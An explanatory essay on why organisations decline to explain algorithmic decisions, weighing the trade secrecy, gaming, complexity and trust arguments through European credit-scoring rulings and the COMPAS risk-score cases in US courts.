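# Why AI systems are hard to explain: secrecy, gaming, complexity and trust

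## Explaining an AI decision, and the four reasons given for not doing so

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that let people understand how an AI system works or why it produced a particular result. It matters outside universities because organisations now leave many decisions about people wholly or partly to software. Lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, insurers use it to set premiums, and tax offices and airport security departments use it to choose whom to inspect. People who lose out from such a decision often ask for the reason, and organisations often decline to give one.

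Organizations that decline to explain an AI decision usually give one of four reasons: the system is a trade secret, people who knew how it worked would game it, it is too complex for anyone to explain, or an explanation would not make people trust it anyway. These reasons rest on different claims, so evidence against one may not weaken the others, even though all four sound like the same refusal to the person asking.

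### Models, inputs and weights

A model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, called inputs, and returns a result, such as a score or a yes or no. In the simplest lending models, each input has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. For example, a lender might give 30 points for a clean payment record and 20 for a steady job, subtract 25 for each existing loan, and lend to anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with a clean record, a steady job and one existing loan scores 25 and is refused. Anyone who knows the weights can check the sum and see that without the existing loan, the applicant would have scored 50 and been approved.

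People can write such a table by hand, but in machine learning a program works out the weights from past cases with known outcomes, such as several thousand old loans with records of which borrowers repaid. The program repeatedly compares the model's results with the known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, a process called training. A model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some cases back for testing. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes training on 80% of the data and testing on the other 20%.

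Training can produce models other than a points table. One is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a reader can follow from top to bottom. Another is a set of several hundred such trees that vote on each case, which tends to improve accuracy, though no single tree then accounts for the result. A third is a neural network, in which the inputs feed a layer of intermediate values, each a weighted mixture of the inputs, and these values feed either another layer or the final result. A neural network is called trained once a program has adjusted its weights.

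Even a small neural network is hard to interpret. One with ten inputs, a single layer of twenty intermediate values and one result has 220 weights (ten times twenty, plus twenty). The applicant's income affects the result by twenty routes, and may raise the score along some and lower it along others. Networks also apply a step between layers that is not plain addition, such as turning every negative value into zero, so the effect of income depends on the other inputs. Someone could see all 220 weights and still be unable to say how much income mattered. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights.

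### Disclosure and explanation

Disclosure means handing over facts about a system, such as its code, weights, inputs or training data, whether or not anyone understands them. Explanation means giving an account that lets a particular person understand how the system works or why it gave a particular result. If a bank sent those 220 weights to a refused applicant, it would disclose a great deal without explaining anything. It could instead explain the refusal by writing "your existing loan brought you below our limit", which reveals far too little for anyone to rebuild the model. A good argument against disclosure is therefore not necessarily a good argument against explanation.

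Explaining a whole system is also different from explaining one result. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates how a model works in general from questions such as why it did not give the result someone expected, and what would have to change for it to do so. One person may need both kinds of answer. A doctor who starts using a program that estimates patients' risks first wants an overview, and later wants to know why the program rated a particular patient as it did.

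A bank in Berlin automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit rating and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and did not address his case, according to *Bank fined for GDPR breach* by the law firm MTR Legal. The Berlin data protection commissioner fined the bank 300,000 euros under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The bank owed him the main reasons for his rejection, including the data it had used and the deciding factors, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority, NCPDP. The Hamburg commissioner reported a similar case in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), in which a financial company was fined 492,000 euros after it turned down creditworthy card applicants and answered their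 requests for reasons inadequately.

The computer scientist Ed Felten also distinguishes explanations from justifications in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* An explanation identifies what caused a result, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the result acceptable. Judges give justifications, and a judge whose painful knee has affected a decision will still sincerely cite the law. The two are easier to separate in software, because an investigator can establish which inputs went into the calculation and then ask whether they should have.

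### One refused loan and four people who might ask about it

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He asked why. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that its decision needed no justification. It then said that the decision was based on a score from a credit scoring service, which used statistical methods and did not consider individual creditworthiness.

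Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. It found that the man had no record of missed payments, so the system had scored him on factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. The system awarded points according to how common poor credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Svea Ekonomi had not looked at his income.

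That last sentence is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. It is close to what applicants need, because they ask about their own case either to get a better result next time or to contest the one they have. In Finland, the explanation couldn't help the man get a better result, since he couldn't change his mother tongue, but it was a great help in contesting the decision. The ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which found it remarkable that a woman or a Swedish speaker would have got the credit. In March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

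A regulator has to know how the system treats everybody. Here that meant knowing the full set of inputs and the rule for awarding points, which a letter about a single refusal would not have contained. Finland's financial regulator later took up the ruling in *FIN-FSA points banks' attention on the requirement of non-discriminatory treatment*, advising that banks may use legally protected characteristics in a credit decision only where the law provides a justification. An inspector can check for that without knowing anything about a particular applicant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may also want rigorous documentation as proof of compliance.

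A rival lender would want the points table and the population statistics behind it, and could use both without understanding why they worked, so disclosure alone would be enough. It would have no interest in why one man could not buy his building materials. Surveys of the audiences for explanations tend to leave rivals out. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people its decisions affect, and regulators, judges or auditors. The omission is reasonable, since nobody owes a competitor an explanation, but a competitor can read whatever a company publishes for its customers.

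An engineer wants to find out whether the model works and where it goes wrong, for example whether living in the countryside really predicts missed payments or only tends to accompany something else that does. The tribunal held that nobody could infer a person's ability to pay from his place of residence, even with statistics; an engineer would want to test that on the data. In a comment on Felten's post, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich complained that designers often choose inputs such as sex and age because they are easy to measure, when the true causes are something else. Engineers have also been the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists mostly used methods for explaining single results to check models before release, and that organisations seldom passed these explanations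 on to the people affected.

People in different roles need different explanations of the same AI decision. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) gives the example of a diagnosis from an X-ray. A radiologist needs to hear about visual features in the image, another physician about what those features mean, and a developer about the model's weights.

Once the ombudsman had the inputs, the Finnish score was not hard to understand, but the company lacked a justification in Felten's sense. It pointed to economic reasons, according to the ombudsman's statement on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and the tribunal did not accept that these excused the discrimination. The tribunal did not decide what explanation the company owed its other customers. In April 2019 a different official, the Data Protection Ombudsman, dealt with a separate complaint against Svea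 Ekonomi. The EDPB's press release on that case, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), records that the company's notices still did not describe the logic well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision.

### The four reasons as arguments

Organisations seldom spell out their reasons in full. Set out with the premises they need, they look like this. The trade secret argument comes first:

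1. The workings of the system are valuable to its owner because competitors do not know them.
2. An explanation good enough for the people affected would reveal enough for competitors to copy those workings.
3. Owners who lose their advantage in this way suffer a real loss, and companies that expect to lose it will invest less in such systems.
4. The loss outweighs what the people affected would gain.
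5. Therefore the owner may withhold the explanation.

The first premise roughly matches the legal test for a trade secret. The second can lead people to confuse disclosure with explanation. It is plausible for a complete points table, but less so for a two-sentence explanation of one refusal. The argument also reaches into government. De Laat points out that public bodies buy software for tax collection, border control and airport security, or hand the whole job to a contractor, so a company's property claim may keep a citizen from learning the state's reasons.

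The gaming argument concerns the people whom the system judges:

1. The system relies on proxies, measurable things that it uses in place of what the organisation cares about, such as past payments for future reliability.
2. People who learn what the proxies are can change them without changing what the proxies stand for.
3. For enough people, the change costs less than it brings in.
4. The system's results then become less accurate, to the harm of those who depend on them.
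5. Therefore the organisation should keep the proxies from the people it judges.

The first premise matters more than it may seem to. De Laat contrasts predictive models with the rankings on restaurant and hotel websites. Diners' ratings measure the food, so a restaurant owner who learns that food counts can only respond by cooking better (or by buying fake reviews, which is a separate problem). A history of credit card use only predicts whether somebody will repay. A borrower who discovers that lenders hold credit cards against applicants can cancel the cards and be no more reliable than before. Similarly, a tax evader might stop making large donations to charity, and a terrorist might stop paying for plane tickets in cash. Every such evasion has a drawback for the person, and some proxies are nearly impossible to evade, such as the Finnish applicant's age and mother tongue.

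Secrecy and gaming are both claims that openness does harm. The complexity argument is a claim about what anyone is able to do:

1. The model's result depends on a very large number of weights acting together.
2. Nobody, expert or otherwise, can follow the whole calculation, even with all of it to hand.
3. Any account short enough to follow leaves out so much that it misreports what produced the result.
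4. Therefore nobody can give a true explanation.

An organisation can make the complexity argument in good faith, but Felten accepts only part of it. However complex a model is, he writes, its operator can always answer what-if questions by running it again with the applicant one year older, or with another $1,000 of income. Complexity would then prevent people from understanding the whole system, but not from learning which factors might have changed one person's result. A reader objected in a comment that some models respond erratically to small changes, so knowing what happens with an extra $500, $1,000 or $1,500 of income may tell an applicant nothing about an extra $501. How much a what-if answer explains therefore depends on how smoothly the model responds to such changes.

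Last comes the trust argument, according to which an explanation would bring no benefit:

1. The purpose of explaining a system is to get people to trust it.
2. People who receive an explanation trust the system no more than they did before.
3. Explanations cost money and effort.
4. Therefore they are not worth giving.

Experiments would have to test the second premise, but an example from Felten shows how it could be true. Suppose a credit model uses the colour of applicants' socks, and rigorous studies show that sock colour predicts default. An applicant could understand this perfectly and still think it an absurd way to lend money. The first premise is a claim about what explanations are for, and people want them for different reasons. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* lists "appropriate" trust as an aim for people who use an AI system to help them decide. For people whose lives the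 decision affects, it lists seeking recourse and contesting the result. If the aim is warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, then an explanation that makes people trust a bad system less has succeeded.

The arguments also differ in how much they depend on the audience. A company that fears copying or gaming could still, in principle, explain its decision in confidence to someone who is neither a competitor nor a loan applicant, such as a judge. But if the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow, the judge could not understand it either.

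### Where the list comes from

Much of this grouping goes back to Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a study of systems that classify and rank people or things, from spam filters to credit scores. Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and its scale.

Deliberate secrecy covers two of the four reasons. The philosopher John Danaher separates them in a commentary on Burrell, *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), using Google's search ranking as his example. Google keeps the details secret partly so that competitors cannot copy them and partly so that website owners cannot manipulate their position. Burrell's third form is an early version of the complexity argument. As Danaher presents it, a program that derives its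 own rules from enormous numbers of examples may end up with rules that no human can interpret, and fixing that would require a different design rather than new laws or better schooling.

Technical illiteracy matches none of the four reasons. Most people cannot read program code, so publishing it would not help them. Danaher says this kind of opacity has no rationale, sinister or benevolent, and suggests teaching children to code and training journalists to translate. The organisation could also solve the problem by giving a plain-language account, which is perhaps why illiteracy is a poor excuse for not giving one. The trust argument is missing from Burrell's scheme. She was classifying how systems become opaque, and someone who makes the trust argument may have an intelligible system but see no point in explaining it.

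De Laat, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, examined arguments for keeping AI systems opaque. He started from total transparency, the position that organisations should disclose everything to everyone unless somebody can show a good reason not to. He said any demand for transparency has to specify what an organisation discloses and to whom. It might disclose the data it collected, how it built the model, or how it uses the model in decisions, including how much it leaves to the machine. It might disclose these to oversight bodies (which may inspect a system in confidence on behalf of others), the individuals affected, or the general public.

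De Laat weighed four objections to total transparency: privacy, gaming, competition and inherent opacity. The last three correspond to gaming, trade secrecy and complexity, but privacy has no counterpart among the four reasons. Training data contain details about a great many people, which would leak if the datasets were published. But this is an objection to disclosing data, and a lender can explain one applicant's refusal without showing anybody else's records. De Laat does not list trust as an objection. In discussing restaurant rankings, he assumes the opposite, that visitors will come to trust a ranking only if its makers disclose how it works. Because his question is about disclosure, he treats complexity only as a reason that disclosing a model would bring little benefit. Complexity could also make it impossible to explain the model's decisions.

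His answers mostly concern who should receive the information. He thought oversight bodies should be able to demand whole datasets, while individuals should see only their own entries. The public should not learn the proxies as long as people can manipulate them. On competition, he observed that open-source software firms survive and even prosper, but that few companies accept the lesson, so he settled for inspectors bound to secrecy, starting with systems that serve public purposes. For inherent opacity, he proposed either methods that recover an explanation afterwards or models simple enough to read from the start, even if they are somewhat less accurate. He concluded that for the time being only oversight bodies should see everything. Affected individuals should still get a full explanation of the decisions that concern them, which he thought would reveal very little to people hoping to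 game the system.

The support for these conclusions is uneven. De Laat took his examples of gaming from the literature and, as he admits, from his imagination, and he did not measure how often gaming happens or how much damage it does. His position on trade secrets is more a concession to what companies would tolerate in 2017 than a finding that their claims are sound. The Finnish loan case suggests how the arrangement might work in practice. An oversight body obtained what the applicant could not, but only after he had complained, and it took more than a year. Even then, AlgorithmWatch reports, the company's country manager maintained that no outside body should be able to define credit criteria.

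De Laat did not intend the restriction to be permanent. Once designers routinely build models that people can understand and that resist manipulation, he argued, it would make sense to open them to the public. Companies would also have to give up their property claims, which he called "a tall order".

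## Trade secrecy against a right to an explanation in the Vienna phone contract case

De Laat thought that companies would have to give up their property claims before the public could see their models. A dispute in Vienna concerned how much one person can learn while a company keeps its claim. It went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract, at 10 euros a month, with a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

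### A court order that produced no explanation

CK asked the bureau for its reasons under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone takes a decision that significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to comply. The bureau challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when calculating it.

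In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. It found that she could not have understood how the score came about from what the bureau had told her, and that the bureau had not given adequate reasons for withholding more. The ruling became final, but it did not specify what the bureau had to tell her. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the bureau had already done enough, although the bureau had told her nothing new since the ruling. She took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which then had to determine exactly what the bureau had to disclose.

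The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the bureau had processed about her, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the bureau had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because a formula may group the raw facts into ranges. If a bureau gave everyone between 25 and 34 the same value for age, a woman of 34 could not tell from the formula alone that her next birthday would change her score.

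With all four items, CK could have repeated the calculation, but she would still have had to trust the bureau that it had used this formula on her. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the list was to cover at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising them. He was the case's Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the CJEU rules. The list would have let CK check the formula against real cases, but it would also have shown her other people's credit data.

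### A very good score and a refusal

The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information that the bureau gave CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The bureau's account therefore could not explain the refusal, and the CJEU did not establish how the difference arose.

The information CK received was short and easy to follow, but it apparently described a calculation that had not decided her case. More detail about the equal weighting would have helped her understand that calculation, but not why she was refused. She could see that something was wrong only because she had been refused despite a very good score. If the bureau had sent her an equally irrelevant but mediocre score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

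The mismatch also weakens the claim of trade secrecy. A rival credit bureau might profit from knowing the formula, but it would gain nothing from learning which score CK's phone company received.

### What counts as a trade secret

An EU directive of 2016 sets three conditions for a trade secret, and information has to meet all of them:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, either as a whole or in the precise way its parts fit together.
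2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under the first condition, a combination of familiar parts can be a secret. Anyone in the credit business could guess that a bureau looks at age and address, but not how much each counts. A bureau could therefore tell CK that her address had counted against her and still keep the combination secret. The second condition rules out facts such as her own date of birth, which has no commercial value as a secret.

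The formula is a better candidate for trade secrecy. According to Richard de la Tour, the Vienna court noted that Austria's Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers regard the algorithm used in profiling as a trade secret. Austrian data protection law went further and, as a general rule, denied people access to their data when access would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The CJEU decided what must happen when a company claims that its formula passes the three-part test, but did not decide whether the bureau's formula passed.

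### Whether a credit bureau decides anything

Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions, and a bureau can say that it makes none, because it only supplies a number and the phone company refuses the customer. The phone company may know only that the number was too low. If both positions were right, nobody would owe the customer an explanation of the score.

The CJEU dealt with this in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA had declined to explain its method to her in detail because it was commercially sensitive, according to GRC World Forums. The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet future payments, if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with that person.

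The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, and then asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court said it did. The SCHUFA ruling established that a score could be a decision, but not how detailed an explanation had to be or what to do about trade secrets.

### What the CJEU decided

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU first examined the word "meaningful". It compared translations of the GDPR and found that some, such as the Dutch, call for useful information and others, such as the Spanish, for significant information. It treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information: the GDPR lets people who are subject to certain automated decisions ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

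CK therefore had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters because the profile CK had seen may not have been the one used to refuse her. If the Vienna court found that the two differed, the bureau would have to give her access to the real profile and explain how it had produced that profile.

A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. A credit bureau that sent CK only the formula her expert had asked for would still owe her an explanation.

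The company must also enable her to understand which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation. The CJEU did not examine whether every model can be explained, but under its ruling a company that relies on a model it cannot explain will be in breach.

The CJEU also indicated that the Vienna court might find a counterfactual explanation sufficient. This would tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation need not reveal much about how the scoring works. The lender with the points table, for example, can truthfully write to its refused applicant that it would have approved him without the existing loan. A competitor who reads that letter learns that loans count against applicants, which it would have guessed, but not that a loan is worth 25 points or that the limit is 40.

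This undermines the second premise of the trade secret argument, that an explanation good enough for the person affected would let competitors copy the system. Richard de la Tour similarly thought that honouring the right to an explanation would not infringe a trade secret in most cases, because the right does not extend to technical details such as the algorithm. The secret is less well protected when the model is simple and many applicants are refused. A competitor that collected several hundred letters explaining refusals based on a three-line points table could narrow down the weights considerably.

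When an explanation would still reveal something secret, the CJEU requires the company to submit the information it believes is protected to the competent regulator or court. That body, rather than the company, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A regulator is well placed to do this, since the GDPR lets it demand whatever information it needs and binds its staff to professional secrecy. Because the weighing must be done case by case, a country cannot fix the outcome in advance, and the CJEU held that EU law precludes Austria's general exclusion.

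The Vienna court had seen a drawback in confidential review, since CK would not get the details herself and might be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision. But confidential review suits her case, because a judge could compare the bureau's explanation with its records, and with the scores of 25 other people, without showing those people's data to CK.

### Keeping the formula from people who could read it

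Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, doubt that the CJEU helped consumers. Katja Langenbucher is a law professor in Frankfurt, and Kevin Bauer is a professor who works on AI in business. They accept that most customers could not understand a scoring formula, but say a customer could take it to a specialist, as patients take scans they cannot read to a second doctor. Mathematical methods can condense even a complicated model into something that a layperson, or at least an expert, can follow. If customers have no right to the formula, they argue, independent experts cannot interpret it for them, audit the model or help them in court.

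They also see a risk in counterfactual explanations. Only the bureau can run its model, so it alone can calculate what would have changed the result. Often several counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and the bureau can choose the one that makes it look best. In the Finnish loan case, a company that had to give only one counterfactual could have mentioned the applicant's mother tongue and left out his sex. He could not have discovered the omission without access to the model.

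The CJEU held that a formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid anyone to hand one over. Richard de la Tour wrote that a company may provide its formula voluntarily if it adds an explanation. But a bureau that claims trade secrecy will not volunteer its formula, so the objection holds for any expert the customer hires.

It is weaker against experts who work for a court or regulator, like the one in Vienna, because they can inspect a model in confidence. But the duty to submit secrets covers information that the company owes the customer and believes to be protected. If the company does not owe her the formula, it can argue that it need not submit the formula either. A regulator could still demand it under its general powers, but would first have to decide to investigate.

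Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter standard that would have met part of the objection. He wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify that the method and criteria led to the result, but the CJEU did not include this in its answer. Langenbucher and Bauer propose instead that a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, have direct access to the model, produce explanations in a standard form and give them to people on request. Customers would not have to rely on the bureau's choice of counterfactual, and the formula would stay confidential. This arrangement would protect people better than review after a complaint, which helps only those who suspect something is wrong.

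### How Austria has applied the ruling

Within two weeks the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for credit bureaus. It said a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough, because an explanation had to address the individual's own case. Bureaus that claimed trade secrecy would have to submit the secrets to the authority, and those that failed to explain or cooperate could be fined.

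The Federal Administrative Court applied the new procedure on 28 May 2025, in a case that had begun with a complaint in 2018. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the credit bureau argued that its scoring method was a trade secret. Despite repeated requests from the court, it neither specified which information was secret nor submitted it for review. The court rejected the argument and gave the bureau four weeks to explain. The bureau had also said that it held no specific scoring data on the man who complained, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent other companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018. Those scores indicated very good creditworthiness.

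The bureau did not produce a real secret, so the court never had to weigh one against a customer's interest. As in CK's case, the bureau had given the customer misleading information about his own scores, and correcting it would not have helped a competitor.

In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a case against another bureau, KSV1870. A man had applied for an electricity and gas contract through an agent. Within a minute the supplier sent him a welcome message and then a refusal on credit grounds. He said that KSV1870 had scored him at 403, on a scale where higher is worse, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with 400 or more. After he complained, KSV1870 reviewed the score by hand and improved it. By the time the supplier offered him a different tariff, he had signed a worse contract elsewhere.

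KSV1870 argued that it only passed on information, and that its calculation method was a business secret, so it had to describe only the principle. The authority applied the SCHUFA ruling and held that the score was itself an automated decision. It ordered KSV1870 to state which of the man's data it had used, the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation, and how each input had influenced the result, all in terms an average person could understand. This requires more than a single counterfactual such as "without this entry you would have passed", which does not show how much the other inputs counted.

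The authority also prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about the man for automated decisions without his consent. It allowed the supplier to automate its own decisions because it received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and checking even 6,000 by hand would have taken about 3,000 hours. But despite that volume, the supplier still owed him the same explanation that KSV1870 did.

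Two judgments of 11 June 2026 by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, went in favour of credit bureaus. In one, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the score, and the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the bureau's appeal, reasoning that companies generally rely on such scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anybody had made a specific decision about the man based on his score. Under Article 15(1)(h), the possibility of such a decision is not enough. CK had been refused a contract and so could use this right, but someone who wants to understand a score before applying for anything cannot.

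The other judgment concerned the statistics that go into a score. PPC Land reports that a man asked a bureau for the statistical values it had used to rate him. He argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had selected them by his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025 and ordered the bureau to hand them over. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reversed that decision, holding that a person's score is personal data but that general economic statistics that may be the same for many people do not become personal data just because a bureau uses them to calculate the score.

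The Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided only whether the man could obtain the statistics under the general right to see one's own data. It expressly left open whether a bureau must disclose them under Article 15(1)(h), as part of the logic of an automated decision. That question, the subject of parallel proceedings, can matter a great deal to an applicant. In the Finnish loan case, the man who wanted building materials was refused partly because of the proportion of men with poor credit records, which was not information about him.

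## The secret COMPAS risk score and the simple rules that match it

A judge in Wisconsin consulted a secret risk score before sending Eric Loomis to prison. Unlike CK, Loomis could not rely on a European law that entitles people to an explanation, so he argued that the secrecy denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair legal procedure.

The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called equivant. COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since its launch in 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* It uses 137 questions, answered from a person's criminal file and an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, one asks whether the person's parents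 have ever been in jail or prison, and another asks how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited COMPAS, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

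At a later hearing, a defence expert testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Loomis relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought his situation was different because he and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. He could check the 21 questions it listed and the answers recorded for him, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. The court ruled against him in July 2016, 7-0 according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*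 (2016).

The court did limit how judges may use the score. It may not decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The company has invoked its property rights to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
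- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
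- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not whether to adjust the score up or down, or by how much. For example, if a defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme, the judge cannot tell how many points to take off without knowing how many COMPAS added for drug use.

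Loomis also objected that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it only compared men with other men. The formula was secret, so the two sides could not settle this, and without the weights Loomis could not show how much of his high score came from being a man. The court held that taking sex into account made the score more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

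The US Supreme Court asked the solicitor general for the government's views on the case and then declined to hear it, as Written Description (2017) reports.

### One wrong answer on a prison form

The Wisconsin court assumed that people can protect themselves by checking the inputs to their scores. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, checked his. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had gone to prison at 16 for his part in a robbery in which a man died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

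Rodríguez found that the official who filled in his form had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". He was sure the answer should have been "no", but without the weights he could not show that it mattered. After many years in prison, he knew inmates with similar backgrounds who let him see their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When an official changed another prisoner's answer to that question from "yes" to "no", that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1.

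The official responsible for Rodríguez's form agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody recalculated his score. The board had denied him parole partly because of that score. Six months later, after a hearing in January 2017, it granted him parole despite the old score. A counterfactual explanation like the one the CJEU suggested for CK would have shown him at the outset what he had to work out from other men's papers.

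### Trade secrets as evidence

A defendant who wants evidence from someone else normally has to show that it is likely to be relevant. If the holder can claim a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence, the defendant often has to persuade the judge, without having seen the evidence, that it could be necessary to the defence. Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that trade secrets should not have this privilege in criminal cases, because it is ahistorical, harms defendants and is unnecessary for protecting the owner.

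Trade secret law protects a company against competitors who obtain its methods by spying or fraud, and a prisoner is not a competitor. Courts in civil cases already make companies share secrets with their opponents under a protective order, which forbids any use outside the case and lets the judge punish a breach as contempt of court. A federal judge in Delaware once ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its formula under such an order. Coca-Cola chose to concede some of the disputed facts instead, so not every owner trusts these orders. Wexler accepts that they can fail, for instance because the other side's expert may be a competitor, but thinks it unfair to make the accused bear that risk.

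The vendor, equivant, argues that the formula is what it sells. One of its executives, quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, called the algorithms the key to the product and a core part of the business. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA-matching program TrueAllele, has similarly told courts that anyone who saw his code could copy it and put him out of business. A judge in a Pennsylvania murder case accepted this argument and refused the defendant access to the code, adding that Perlin might otherwise decline to testify for the prosecution. The defendant was still acquitted.

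Perlin's prediction is hard to believe because the makers of STRmix, his main competitor, let defendants examine its code under a protective order and claimed 54% of the American market in 2017. Its developer credits its success to training and support rather than code. The makers of HunchLab, which forecasts where crimes will happen, used only open-source code and said the model took up a tiny part of their time. Companies that choose openness may be the ones with the least to lose from it, but these two still found customers. The New York City medical examiner's office had no customers to lose, but it claimed the same protection for DNA software it had written with public money. When a federal judge ordered access, experts found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

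American law on access still varies by state. *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (Samuelson, 2017) points out that judges created the trade secret privilege in most states, so they can also correct it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, but a year later, in *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had not seen the code. A 2019 Idaho statute bars makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to block such access. Members of Congress have twice proposed writing Wexler's argument into federal law through the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, according to Wexler's curriculum vitae (2025).

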